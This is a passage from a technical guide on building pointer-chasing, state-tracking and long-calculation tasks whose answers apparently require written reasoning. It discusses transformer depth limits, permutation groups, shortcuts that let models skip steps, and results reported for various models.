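where the brackets mean rounding down. Eight hops take five layers, and sixteen take six. The method costs almost nothing in width. One attention head per layer is enough, and the list of numbers for each token has a fixed length, however long the string or the trail. Each number only has to be precise enough to record a position in the string. The cost lies in the amount of parallel work, since every token does a lookup in every layer.

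A much shallower transformer probably cannot do the task unless it is very wide. Sanford and colleagues derived this from a conjecture about networks of computers that each hold a small part of the data. Under the conjecture, the number of communication rounds the computers need to tell one loop of N points from two loops of N/2 points grows with the logarithm of N.

Small transformers can also learn the method. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet, with up to 16 hops. The four-layer model did well up to 4 hops, the five-layer model up to 8 and the six-layer model up to 16, so each added layer doubled the number of hops a model could handle. The models' attention patterns closely matched intermediate results of the proven construction.

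The six-layer model had at most 5 million parameters, yet it answered 16-hop questions directly because it had been trained on them. A task that forces a general-purpose model to write out its reasoning may therefore stop doing so once a developer trains the model to answer such questions directly.

### How far current models get

Without that practice, much larger models have managed only a few hops. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, correctly answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions. The prompt included lookup tables and repeated both the question and the tables. This setup was easier than the recipe above in one respect, because the tables contained real facts, such as Nobel Prize winners by year, and the model may have remembered some of them. It also used a different table for each hop.

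In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on a related task. Each point can have several outgoing links, and the model has to say whether a path connects two given points. With reasoning switched off, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the networks grew from 5 to 101 points. With reasoning on, it was almost perfect.

Dai and Fan used far longer chains. Claude Sonnet 5 followed them reliably up to 299 links, and GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash still succeeded at 320, where the test ended. However, the models could produce up to 8,192 tokens per reply, or about 27 tokens per link for a chain of 300, so these are not direct-answer results. The counting scores that Dai and Fan list for comparison also come from runs with reasoning on.

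These results leave a wide range of usable trail lengths. Opus 4.5 already made errors at four hops when answering directly, while the newer models could follow about 300 links in writing. Newer models may also manage more than four hops directly, so a first scan with 200 words could start at 4 hops and keep doubling the trail length up to 64.

### How much the model has to write

Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a model can solve a k-hop item by writing k tokens. In their proof, the model writes each word it reaches, and each forward pass looks up only the latest one. The number of tokens does not depend on the table size, so eight hops take eight tokens whether the table has 20 rows or 2,000.

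The path-finding task given to GPT-5.2 takes many more reasoning tokens than pointer chasing. For the type of model analysed, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of links in the network. Giving each word only one outgoing link therefore keeps the written reasoning short and easy to check.

The k tokens are an upper bound, and a capable model may need fewer. If it can do three hops in one pass, it can cover 24 hops by writing only every third word, or eight words in total. So if a model writes all 24, many of them may be unnecessary.

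Sanford and colleagues prove a lower bound of k written tokens, but only for single-layer transformers. The bound also excludes models whose width, multiplied by the number of heads and the bits per number, is at least on the order of N/k^6, where N is the input length. At eight hops, k^6 is 262,144, so the bound doesn't apply to prompts of ordinary length.

Tomlinson and colleagues also prove a limit on direct answers. If a model has L layers and can fetch at most b table entries in each, it cannot reliably follow 2 × L × b + 3 hops or more in a sufficiently large table. With 60 layers and one entry per layer, it could not reliably follow 123 hops or more. But the proof assumes that attention can fetch only the original entries and a summary of fixed size. It does not allow attention to fetch the two-hop and four-hop entries that pointer doubling stores in the rows, so a transformer that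 has learned doubling could exceed this limit.

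## Build a state-tracking task

In a state-tracking task, the prompt describes a situation, lists a series of changes and asks about the result. Pointer chasing applies the same table at every step, whereas here each step can apply a different change. The usual notation is

q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t).

Here q_t is the state after t updates, σ_t is the t-th update, and δ is the rule that gives the new state for each combination of old state and update. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) calls such a system a semiautomaton. A light switch is a simple example. It has two states, and each update either flips it or leaves it alone.

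A harder example uses five objects, A to E, in five places. Five digits specify each update. The update 21435 means that place 1 receives what was in place 2, place 2 receives what was in place 1, and so on.

| Step | Update | Places 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 21435 | B A D C E |
| 2 | 51234 | E B A D C |
| 3 | 51234 | C E B A D |
| 4 | 21435 | E C A B D |

If the question is what is in place 3 at the end, the answer is A. The two moves in this example, a double swap and a shift, are enough to reach all 60 arrangements in the group A5, as *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) points out.

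The obvious method takes one step per update. Whether a model needs that many steps depends on the rule δ, and a much shorter method works for many natural systems.

### Systems with a shortcut of fixed depth

Keeping track of the light switch is the parity problem again. One transformer layer can solve it, because attention adds up all the flips at once and the rest of the layer computes whether the total is odd or even. A dial with 60 positions is no harder, because the order of the turns doesn't matter. The model can add up the turns and take the remainder after dividing by 60.

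A walk along a row of squares looks more serial, but a shallow network can still track it. Each update says "left" or "right", and a move into the wall at either end does nothing. On a row of five squares, a walker who starts on square 3 and goes right, right, right, left ends on square 4, but simply adding up the moves gives square 5. Counting does work from the last time the walker was at a wall, and Liu, Ash and colleagues prove that two layers can find that moment and count from there, however long the row or the list of moves. The two-layer version needs a slightly non-standard layer. With ordinary components, the network has to be wider or somewhat deeper. In a model they trained on this task, some attention heads added up the moves and others picked out the most recent contact with each wall.

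Overwriting is another weak kind of update. If a program sets x to 4 and later to 2, only the last assignment counts, and a model can look for it directly.

A large class of systems can be built from resets and counters. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite-state system breaks down into a chain of simple components, each of which receives the outputs of the earlier ones. A system is solvable if it needs only memory cells that updates can overwrite and counters that wrap around. The number of components does not depend on the length of the list, so a transformer of fixed depth can handle any solvable system.

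Suppose such a chain updates three objects in a row with "rotate", which moves the last object to the front, and "swap", which exchanges the last two. The order of the updates matters, but two counters are enough to track the arrangement, as Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* The first counter records whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. The second adds up the rotations, counting a rotation as backwards if an odd number of swaps came before it. For "rotate, swap, rotate", the two rotations cancel and one swap remains. Following the objects gives the same result: ABC becomes CAB, then CBA, then ACB.

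*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) expresses the same ideas as lines of code, which makes it easier to classify a new task:

| Update | Example | What a shortcut has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Set a constant once | let x = 4 | Find the assignment |
| Overwrite with a value | x = 2 | Find the last assignment |
| Change by a fixed amount | x = x + 5, with wrap-around | Count |
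| Exchange two variables | x, y = y, x | No fixed-depth method known for five or more variables |

A fixed depth can still be large. For solvable systems, Liu, Ash and colleagues prove a depth bound that grows with |Q|² × log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states, and the width can grow exponentially. For lists of practical length, a method whose depth grows slowly with list length may need fewer layers.

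### Combining updates in pairs

As with any A5 list, a model can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, even before it knows the state they apply to. Take the four updates from the example and add 51234, 21435, 51234 and 51234:

| Updates | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 52143 | 53124 (updates 1 to 4) | 32541 (updates 1 to 8) |
| 3 and 4 | 15324 | | |
| 5 and 6 | 15324 | 24153 (updates 5 to 8) | |
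| 7 and 8 | 45123 | | |

When 53124 is followed by 24153, the later update fills place 1 from place 2. The earlier update filled place 2 from place 3, so the combined update fills place 1 from place 3. The other four digits follow in the same way, giving 32541. Applying 32541 to A B C D E gives C B E D A, the same result as applying the eight updates one at a time.

This method works for every semiautomaton, because an update is a list of where each state leads. Pointer doubling is the special case where every update is the same. Liu, Ash and colleagues prove that a transformer can apply the method to T updates using a number of layers proportional to log T, with internal layers whose width grows with |Q|². The shortcut therefore takes less computation when the state space is small. With five places, a combined update is five digits long, whereas pointer doubling in a table of 100 words has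 to store 100 links.

### What transformers learn in training

Liu, Ash and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 different systems, using random lists of 100 updates. The best models exceeded 99% accuracy on new lists for every system, including A5 and S5. Groups in which the order of the updates matters needed more layers. Training was unstable, and the accuracies are from the best of 20 runs.

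The shortcuts were less accurate on lists unlike those in training. In the light-switch task, about half the updates in the training lists flipped the switch, and accuracy fell when the test lists contained many more or many fewer flips. The models had apparently learned to count the flips and then convert familiar totals to odd or even, so they made errors on unfamiliar totals. Accuracy also dropped sharply on lists longer than those in training, and randomly shifting the position numbers during training helped only partly. Models that wrote down the state after each update, with attention biased towards recent tokens, stayed accurate on the longer lists.

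Li and colleagues studied the internal workings of models trained on lists of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. They trained probes to read the state from each layer. They also changed the first rearrangement in a list, then restored the activations from the original run, layer by layer, to see which ones affected the answer.

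They found no sign that the models went through the list one update at a time. The list length that the probes could handle grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if a model combines neighbouring updates and then combines the results. Some models used only this pairwise method, while others first worked out whether the overall rearrangement was even or odd and used the pairwise method for the rest. The second group generally did worse on longer lists, and still got even or odd right at lengths where the full answer was wrong. Even with three objects, where two counters would be enough, the models relied on the pairwise method.

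In both studies, the training data gave the correct state after every update. Transformers learn much less without such labels. When Liu, Ash and colleagues hid most of the intermediate states, their transformers could fail to find a good solution, while a recurrent network still learned the task. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), transformers learned to follow Python programs that shuffle variables, but only when the training text showed the state throughout. Models that He and colleagues trained on the final answer alone did no better than guessing, even on eight turns of the 60-position dial, which one layer could solve in principle.

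Ordinary text rarely describes the full state after every change. This probably helps explain why much larger general-purpose models do so badly when answering directly.

### Choose the group

The choice of group decides how much of the answer a model can get by counting. He and colleagues compare four groups:

| Group | What it describes | Guessing baseline | Accuracy from counting | Ceiling on long lists |
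|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | A dial with 60 positions | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | Even rearrangements of four objects, plus a five-position dial | 1/60 | 1/4 | 1 |
| S5 | All rearrangements of five objects | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| A5 | Even rearrangements of five objects | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

For A4 × Z5, counting gives the position of the dial and sorts the twelve rearrangements of four objects into three sets of four. The small transformers without written steps had found only this part of the method. They identified the right set of four almost every time, then guessed among its members. In S5, some training runs learned the sign (whether the result is even or odd) and scored about 1/60, while others did not and scored about 1/120.

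A5 is the best choice for the task itself because a model can't learn anything about the answer by counting. Z60 and A4 × Z5 are useful controls because they have the same number of possible answers as A5, so a difference in accuracy is more likely to come from the structure of the group.

One small drawback of A5 is that its baseline of 1/60, or about 0.017, is slightly above the 0.01 limit that Bürger and colleagues used. Six objects have 360 even rearrangements, which lowers the baseline to about 0.003. Like A5, the six-object group has no part that splits off as a simpler system, which is the property the hardness proof needs.

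Each update also has to be a random draw from the whole group. If the updates are limited to the double swap and the shift from the example, there are only 16 possible lists of four. In three of these, two adjacent double swaps cancel and leave two shifts, so a model that always answers with the result of two shifts is right 19% of the time. With random draws from all 60 rearrangements, every result is equally likely, however long the list is.

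Single swaps such as "swap places 2 and 5" are easier to read, but they are also easier to guess. Only four of the ten possible swaps move a given object. After n random swaps, the chance that it is back where it started, or never left, is

0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)^n.

With five objects and random swaps, the chance that a given object is in its starting position is 40% after two swaps, 25% after four and close to 20% from eight onwards. In a list of 20 swaps, a given object moves only eight times on average. A model can also work out the sign of the permutation from the number of swaps alone, because every swap flips it.

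### How far small transformers get

In the small transformers that He and colleagues trained on A5, the chain contained the running result after every update. Replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template cut accuracy from 1.000 to about 1/60 at every length up to 128.

Other models answered without a chain. In training, they received the correct running result as a target at every position, and the number of updates they could track grew with their depth:

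| Layers | Updates tracked with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

Doubling the number of layers thus made the tracked part of the list almost four times as long. The figure for eight layers may be too low, because the longest lists in this comparison had 128 updates. With 256 updates, the training budget was too small even for the groups with a known shallow method.

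The models trained to write a chain meet the two-sided standard on A5. However, models trained the same way on Z60 also fell to chance without their chain, although one layer can solve Z60. They had never learned the shortcut because their training didn't require it. So a drop to chance shows that a particular model needs its written steps, but not that every model would. Further training could remove that need on Z60, but not on long enough A5 lists if TC0 and NC1 differ, as most theorists expect.

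Another experiment tested shorter chains. Four-layer models wrote only every second running result, every fourth, and so on, so they had to combine multiple updates between written steps. Every version stayed at chance except the one that wrote all the results. The others probably never learned to combine updates without the intermediate results. Insufficient depth can't explain the failures, at least for chains that skip only a few results, because four layers can track about 30 updates when training provides a target at every position.

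### Recurrent models

A running memory doesn't guarantee that a model can update the state as it reads. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that two state-space models, Mamba and S4, are limited to TC0, like transformers.

They also trained models on A5, A4 × Z5 and Z60, and recorded the fewest layers needed to exceed 90% accuracy at each list length. For A5 and A4 × Z5, transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the lists got longer, although S4 and Mamba often needed fewer than transformers. A traditional recurrent network with a single layer handled all three groups at every length, as did a modified state-space model in which each input determines how the hidden state changes.

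Some newer models include layers that can do this. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent layer that erases and rewrites parts of its memory. A version that can also reverse the sign of stored values can represent any finite system. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, small models built from this version learned to track swaps and overwrites perfectly at training lengths and kept working on lists up to about ten times as long.

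Such layers are not enough on their own. Olmo-3-Hybrid, a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model that combines them with ordinary attention, scored at chance on the same kind of list at every length. After targeted training, however, the model could become able to solve the task without written reasoning, and a longer list might not prevent this. A longer list eventually exceeds a transformer's number of layers, but this kind of recurrent layer performs another update with every token it reads.

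### Put the task into words

He and colleagues gave the A5 problem to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each of the 60 arrangements had a name such as "Upright-North", which described the orientation of an object. The prompt gave the starting orientation, the list of rotations and, for each rotation, a line showing where it led from every orientation. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. These are the results for the largest model, with 200 items per length:

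| Updates | With written reasoning | With the reasoning replaced by filler |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.030 on A5 without its reasoning, whether the experimenters replaced the reasoning or prevented it from the start. With 200 items, 0.030 means six correct answers, and guessing would give about three, so the task meets the half of the standard that concerns performance without reasoning. Written reasoning clearly helps, but none of these models solves the task reliably even with it, so the other half is not met. The best model failed more than a third of the time on four updates with written reasoning, and on 16 it was close to guessing with or without it.

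The controls gave almost the same results. With four updates, the largest model scored 0.60 on Z60 and 0.65 on A4 × Z5 with its reasoning, and close to chance without it. He and colleagues had expected the models to keep their accuracy on these groups, and concluded that they were stepping through the list instead of using the shortcut. The wording may have contributed, because all three groups used the same orientation names and the model couldn't tell from a name which position on a dial it stood for. In this form, the task is close to pointer chasing with a new table at every hop.

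The digit notation avoids the large tables:

```
Places 1 to 5 hold: bell, rope, fish, lamp, coin.
Each row below rearranges them. For example, 2 1 4 3 5 means that
place 1 gets what was in place 2, place 2 gets what was in place 1,
place 3 gets what was in place 4, place 4 gets what was in place 3,
and place 5 stays the same. Apply the rows in order.

5 1 2 3 4
3 2 5 4 1
2 4 1 5 3

What is in place 4 at the end? Reply with one word.
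```

The answer is "coin". A model can find it by working backwards and writing one digit per row: place 4 came from 5, which came from 1, which came from 5. Asking about one place keeps the answer to a single token, but the guessing baseline is 20%. Asking for the whole arrangement lowers the baseline to 1/60, but the answer then takes several tokens, and so several forward passes.

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt about people who swap what they are holding. Its stated answer format, list of options and worked example are worth copying, but it needs two changes. It has only three people, and three objects form a solvable system. It also ends with "Reasoning:", which encourages the model to write out its steps and has to be removed when testing direct answers.

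Updates should refer to places without naming the objects in them. "Move the apple from box 0 to box 1" reveals where the apple is, whereas "swap the contents of boxes 0 and 1" requires the model to know what the boxes hold. Merrill and colleagues note that the wording of a well-known box benchmark makes it easier than the general problem for the same reason.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined how pretrained models handle that benchmark. At the last token of the question, probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box the question asked about. Probes for the location of every object were right less than 30% of the time. The model collected the relevant mentions in parallel once the question named a box, rather than keeping a record of all the boxes as it read. Tang and colleagues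 suspect that it can do this because each update names the objects. That would also explain why they found nothing like the pairwise combination seen in the models Li and colleagues trained.

Updates that overwrite earlier values also shorten a task. If the last assignment to x is on line 90 of 100, earlier changes to x don't matter unless an earlier line copied x into another variable. A designer can check for this by counting the steps at which changing a value could still alter the final answer. If every update only rearranges the items, no update becomes irrelevant this way.

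A more realistic setting does not necessarily make a task more serial. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) uses a file-system task in which messages announce that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked. Leaving out the new value is a good way to make a model work out the state. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file violated a lock, compared with 1.4 to 2.3% with reasoning. But each lock only toggles between two states, and a standard episode had only three changes. Most attempts violated no lock even without written reasoning, so reasoning helped but was not necessary.

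For a five-place task, direct answers are likely to fail within a few updates. Dai and Fan gave Gemma-4-26b a series of swaps among three to five objects and had it answer immediately. It was always right after one swap, right 88 to 94% of the time after two, and right 40 to 75% of the time after three or four. It could report the last swap correctly every time, so it had trouble updating the state rather than reading the text. Accuracy after three or four swaps was still well above guessing, so a first scan could use 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates.

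Models can also fail on much longer lists even with written reasoning. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models on inputs of up to tens of thousands of tokens. All of them did well when updates only set or overwrote values, but accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens when updates changed a variable by a fixed amount or swapped two variables' values. Format also affected accuracy, at least for smaller pretrained models, which did much better on some layouts than on the same updates written as changes to spreadsheet cells. So if accuracy with written reasoning is low, the designer should try another layout and a shorter list before concluding that the model cannot do the steps.

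## Build a long calculation

In a long calculation, the model applies arithmetic to a number, then to the result, and so on. This is a form of state tracking in which the state is a number. The prompt needs no table because the model can already add and multiply. Such chains are easy to generate and check, but many of them have a parallel shortcut. A designer can find it by testing whether two neighbouring updates merge into one update of the same kind.

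### Check whether two updates merge

Additions merge, because adding 4 and then 9 is the same as adding 13. Linear updates, which multiply by one number and add another, merge too. For 3x + 5 followed by 7x + 2,

7 × (3x + 5) + 2 = 21x + 37.

Starting from 4, the separate steps give 17 and then 121, and the merged update gives 121 at once. In general, ax + b followed by cx + d is

(ca)x + (cb + d).

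The merged update is still only two numbers, however many updates it combines. A model can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, as in other state-tracking tasks. The same is true modulo any number m, where each step keeps only the remainder after division by m.

Linear chains can be shallower still. After T updates with multipliers a_1 to a_T and added numbers b_1 to b_T, the result is

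x_T = (a_1 × … × a_T) × x_0 + the sum over t of b_t × (a_(t+1) × … × a_T).

A linear chain expands into a sum of products, and a circuit can compute the products in parallel and then add them. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can multiply or add a whole list of numbers, so a linear chain of any length is in TC0.

Chains of 2 × 2 matrices (square grids of four numbers) can also be multiplied in pairs, since the product of two is another 2 × 2 matrix. But nobody knows a fixed-depth method that works for all such chains, because products of certain matrices modulo 5 encode products in A5.

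### What models do with sums

A model may be unable to use the shortcut even when a task has low serial depth. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the model looks up a number under a key at each step and adds it to a running total. Without written reasoning, leading models managed only a few additions. When the keys stood for 2 × 2 matrices, even the biggest models failed to multiply two of them. According to the paper, models could in theory learn to do the additions directly, so the result may not last.

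Small models have already learned much longer sums. Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, trained a four-layer transformer to add 64 numbers modulo 974,269. It got 97.0% of answers right to within a 5% tolerance. A sum modulo q starts again from zero whenever it reaches q, and ordinary training makes little progress when this happens often. To make it happen less, the researchers sometimes asked for the answer modulo a multiple of q.

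In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on chains of up to five additions and subtractions modulo 23. When the lines always appeared in the order of the calculation, the model solved every five-step chain, 99% of six-step chains and nearly 90% of seven-step chains without writing out the steps. The researchers swapped internal activations between runs and found that the model worked out the intermediate results one at a time, at successively higher layers.

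With the lines in random order, training produced a different method. Take this chain:

```
a = 6 + 2
b = a - 3
c = 4 + b
```

A model can find c by adding the numbers with their signs, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, without working out a or b. This shortcut fails if the second line is b = 3 − a. Models trained on shuffled lines solved 92% of five-step problems with no subtracted variables, 20% with one subtracted variable, and 4% with two, which is about what random guessing would give.

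Larger models showed the same weakness. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the lines subtracted a variable. It scored higher than that on nine-step problems with no such lines.

Subtracting a variable therefore defeats the shortcut these models had learned, but it does not make the calculation more serial, because the update 3 − x is linear, with a multiplier of −1. In the changed example, c is 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, so a model only has to count the sign changes between each number and the answer. A newer model may have learned to do this.

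### How the answer leaks

Some calculations give away the answer even to a model that cannot merge updates. Suppose the task is to multiply ten random digits from 0 to 9 modulo 10. The result is 0 whenever the full product is divisible by 10, so at least one digit must be even and at least one must be 0 or 5. The chances of missing these conditions are:

- no even digit: 0.5^10, or about 0.001
- no 0 or 5: 0.8^10, or about 0.107
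- neither, so that every digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9: 0.4^10, or about 0.0001

The last case is included in both of the others, so the chance of getting 0 is 1 − 0.001 − 0.107 + 0.0001, or about 89%. A model that always answers "0" would score about 89% on a task that nominally takes ten steps.

Adding a number after each multiplication makes the answers more varied, but a multiplier of 0 still erases everything before it. Some other multipliers erase part of the state. If the last update is 5x + 1 modulo 10, the answer is 1 or 6, so a model can guess correctly half the time by reading only that line. A small modulus also makes the updates easier to memorise. There are only 100 different linear updates modulo 10, and a model could learn the result of combining any two of them.

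A study of latent reasoning shows how much this can matter. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small transformers on chains of the form

s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (modulo 50),

with 2 to 31 hops. Instead of writing, the models took six latent steps before answering. With two or three hops, the researchers could usually read the intermediate results from the models' activations. From four hops on, they could reliably read only the last one or two.

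This does not necessarily mean the models had stopped calculating. The updates are linear, so a model could merge them, and a search for the intermediate results could miss the merged updates. Another reason, according to Liang and Pan, is that a modulus of 50 erases earlier steps. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible values. Once the multipliers together contain a factor of 2 and two factors of 5, the starting value no longer affects the result. With multipliers drawn from 1 to 49, this happens within 10 steps in about 60% of chains and within 31 steps in about 99%.

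With a prime modulus, no multiplier between 1 and the modulus erases the value it multiplies. Liang and Pan found that accuracy dropped sharply for prime moduli, but sorting moduli into prime and non-prime is too coarse. The second column below gives the calculated chance that ten steps erase the starting value. The other columns give accuracy over chains of all lengths up to 31 hops.

| Modulus | Start erased after 10 steps | Direct answer | Latent steps | Written steps |
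|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 0% | 5% | 9% | 100% |
| 46 | 20% | 6% | 17% | 94% |
| 49 | 36% | 9% | 20% | 100% |
| 50 | 60% | 26% | 44% | 100% |
| 48 | 92% | 46% | 91% | 100% |

Accuracy without written steps rises with the chance of erasure across all ten moduli tested, from 41 to 50. A modulus of 46 behaves almost like a prime because only one multiplier, 23, removes its larger factor. Much of the accuracy at 48 and 50 therefore probably comes from chains that are shorter than they look. Written steps did not always help. At modulus 43, the model reached only 29% accuracy with them, so it had not learned the task properly.

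A designer who uses linear updates should choose a prime modulus and leave out 0 as a multiplier. This prevents any update from erasing information about earlier values, but a series of updates can still be combined into a single linear update.

### Updates with no known short merge

Nonlinear updates usually become more complicated when you merge them into one formula. Applying x² + 1 twice gives x⁴ + 2x² + 2. Each further step doubles the highest power, so the merged formula for ten steps starts with x^1024.

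This growth doesn't prevent shortcuts when the modulus is small. Modulo 10, the same update takes 0 to 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and back to 0. The cycle repeats every six steps, so a thousand steps from 0 give the same answer as four. Any update on m values can be written as a table with m rows, and a model can merge two tables as in pointer doubling. A nonlinear rule prevents merging only when the table is too large to build.

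Repeated squaring modulo a large number N is the best-known example. After T squarings, the starting value x has become

x^(2^T) modulo N.

The formula is short, but the only known general way to evaluate it is to do the T squarings one after another. In 1996, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed using this property for "time-lock puzzles", which should take a set time to solve no matter how many computers work on them.

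Someone who knows the factors of N has a shortcut. If N is the product of two different primes p and q, and x shares no factor with N, the powers of x repeat after at most (p − 1) × (q − 1) steps. Squaring x T times gives x^(2^T), so they only need the remainder of 2^T after division by (p − 1) × (q − 1). For N = 77 = 7 × 11, that divisor is 60. If 2 is squared ten times, the exponent is 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the result is 2^4 = 16. Squaring step by step gives the same answer: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. For an N of 2,048 bits, the shortcut replaces a trillion squarings with a few thousand multiplications.

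A model cannot reliably square numbers of hundreds of digits in writing, so the designer needs a smaller N. Anyone can factor a number of four or five digits and then use the shortcut, but the shortcut still needs roughly as many squarings as N has bits. For a four-digit N, it saves nothing on chains of up to about ten steps. Short cycles like the one modulo 77 are still a risk, but the designer can find them by running each chain.

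Cellular automata are another option, but some rules have shortcuts. In Rule 90, a cell is on in the next row if exactly one of its two neighbours is on. Eight of these updates can be replaced by one, because a cell is on after eight steps if exactly one of the cells eight places to its left and right was on at the start. In Rule 110, which has no known general shortcut, a cell is on in the next row unless it and both neighbours are on, or it and its right neighbour are both off.

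The evidence that no shortcut exists is stronger for Rule 110 than for repeated squaring, though neither case is proved. Predicting Rule 110 is in general as hard as any problem in P, while the belief about squaring rests on cryptographers' failure to find a method that avoids factoring. Liu and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that a problem is probably inherently serial if its obvious solution is a long sequence of steps, each depending on the last, as in circuit evaluation. The chain of linear updates fits much of that description, but its steps can still be merged, so a designer should check for merging first.

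Small instances of Rule 110 stay easy because information moves only one cell per step. A cell's state after four steps depends on nine starting cells, so a table with 2^9 = 512 entries covers all four steps at once. For eight steps, the table needs 2^17 = 131,072 entries. A question about a single cell also has a guessing baseline of at least 50%. A model that writes out every row needs many tokens per step.

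### A rule to start with

A practical compromise is to cube a number and add a constant modulo 101:

```
Start with x = 7. Work modulo 101.
1. Replace x with x^3 + 5.
2. Replace x with x^3 + 12.
3. Replace x with x^3 + 88.
What is x? Reply with the number only.
```

The intermediate results are 45 and 35, and the answer is 38. The rule has several advantages:

- Different numbers always have different cubes modulo 101, so no step erases anything.
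- With random starting values and constants, all 101 answers are equally likely, which puts the guessing baseline just below 0.01.
- Each step takes two multiplications of small numbers, which a current model should be able to write out.

Squaring would be easier to calculate, but x and −x have the same square. With a random constant added at each step, only about 16% of the values could still occur after eight squarings modulo a large prime.

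The cubing rule is not proven to have greater serial depth than pointer chasing, because a model could merge 101-row tables. But the prompt does not contain those tables, so the model would have to produce them itself.

The designer should check that the model treats 38 as one token. A useful control replaces x³ with a multiple of x, giving, for example, 17x + 5, and changes nothing else. If direct answers are much more accurate on the control, the model is probably merging the linear updates, although multiplication may be easier for it than cubing. Since models have failed at even a few additions, a first scan can use 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps.

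### Multiplication without written steps

Multiplying two long numbers takes many steps by the school method, but models can be trained to do it without writing those steps, so it is a weaker test of written reasoning than it once seemed. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) did this in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, starting with a GPT-2 Small model that wrote out its partial products. During further training, they deleted the written steps a few tokens at a time, beginning with the earliest, until only the question and the answer remained.

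The resulting model multiplied two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, without writing the 246 tokens of working it had started with. A model trained only on questions and answers scored 0%, as did GPT-4, even when it wrote out its steps. The method was less successful on GSM8K word problems. Mistral 7B scored 51% without written steps, compared with 38% after ordinary training on the answers and 68% with written steps.

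In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined a two-layer model that was trained in the same way and always multiplied four-digit numbers correctly. The first layer combined pairs of digits in parallel and stored the partial products at different tokens. The second layer then collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. With ordinary training, even a 12-layer model stayed below 1% accuracy. It failed on the middle digits, which depend on the most partial products. When the researchers also trained a two-layer model to predict a running sum internally, ordinary training succeeded without any written steps. Two layers were therefore enough, and the difficulty was in learning the method.

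The layout of the digits can also matter. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) arranged the partial products in a grid so that each step involved only neighbouring cells. A cellular automaton with 321 learned parameters, trained on numbers of up to six bits, then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error. It took 4,106 steps, so the result does not show that multiplication is shallow. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

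In Deng's and Bai's experiments, writing the answer gave the models some extra serial computation, because they wrote it one digit at a time, starting with the last, and each digit took another forward pass. In Bai's model, the later passes also read partial products stored at earlier answer digits. A designer can remove this help by asking for only one middle digit, although this raises the guessing baseline to about 10%. Even with this change, multiplication is a poor choice for a task meant to require written reasoning. Constant-depth circuits can multiply numbers of any length, and written reasoning already added little for Claude Opus 4.8 in tests by Dhoot and colleagues.

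### School word problems

Word problems are closer to ordinary use than synthetic chains, and written reasoning helps with them a great deal. Across three models, Kurtulush found that it raised accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, by 54 to 68 percentage points. Direct accuracy drops steeply as the number of steps grows, as his results for Qwen-2.5-32B show:

| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, written | MATH, direct | MATH, written |
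|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

However, only 14 GSM8K problems have seven or more steps, so 7.1% means the model solved one.

The step counts are also only a rough measure of serial depth. For GSM8K they are the number of calculator operations in the solution, and for MATH the number of equations. Finding the cost of three separate purchases and then the total takes several operations, but the first three do not depend on each other. The low agreement on Kurtulush's labels (κ = 0.293) concerned the type of computation, not these counts.

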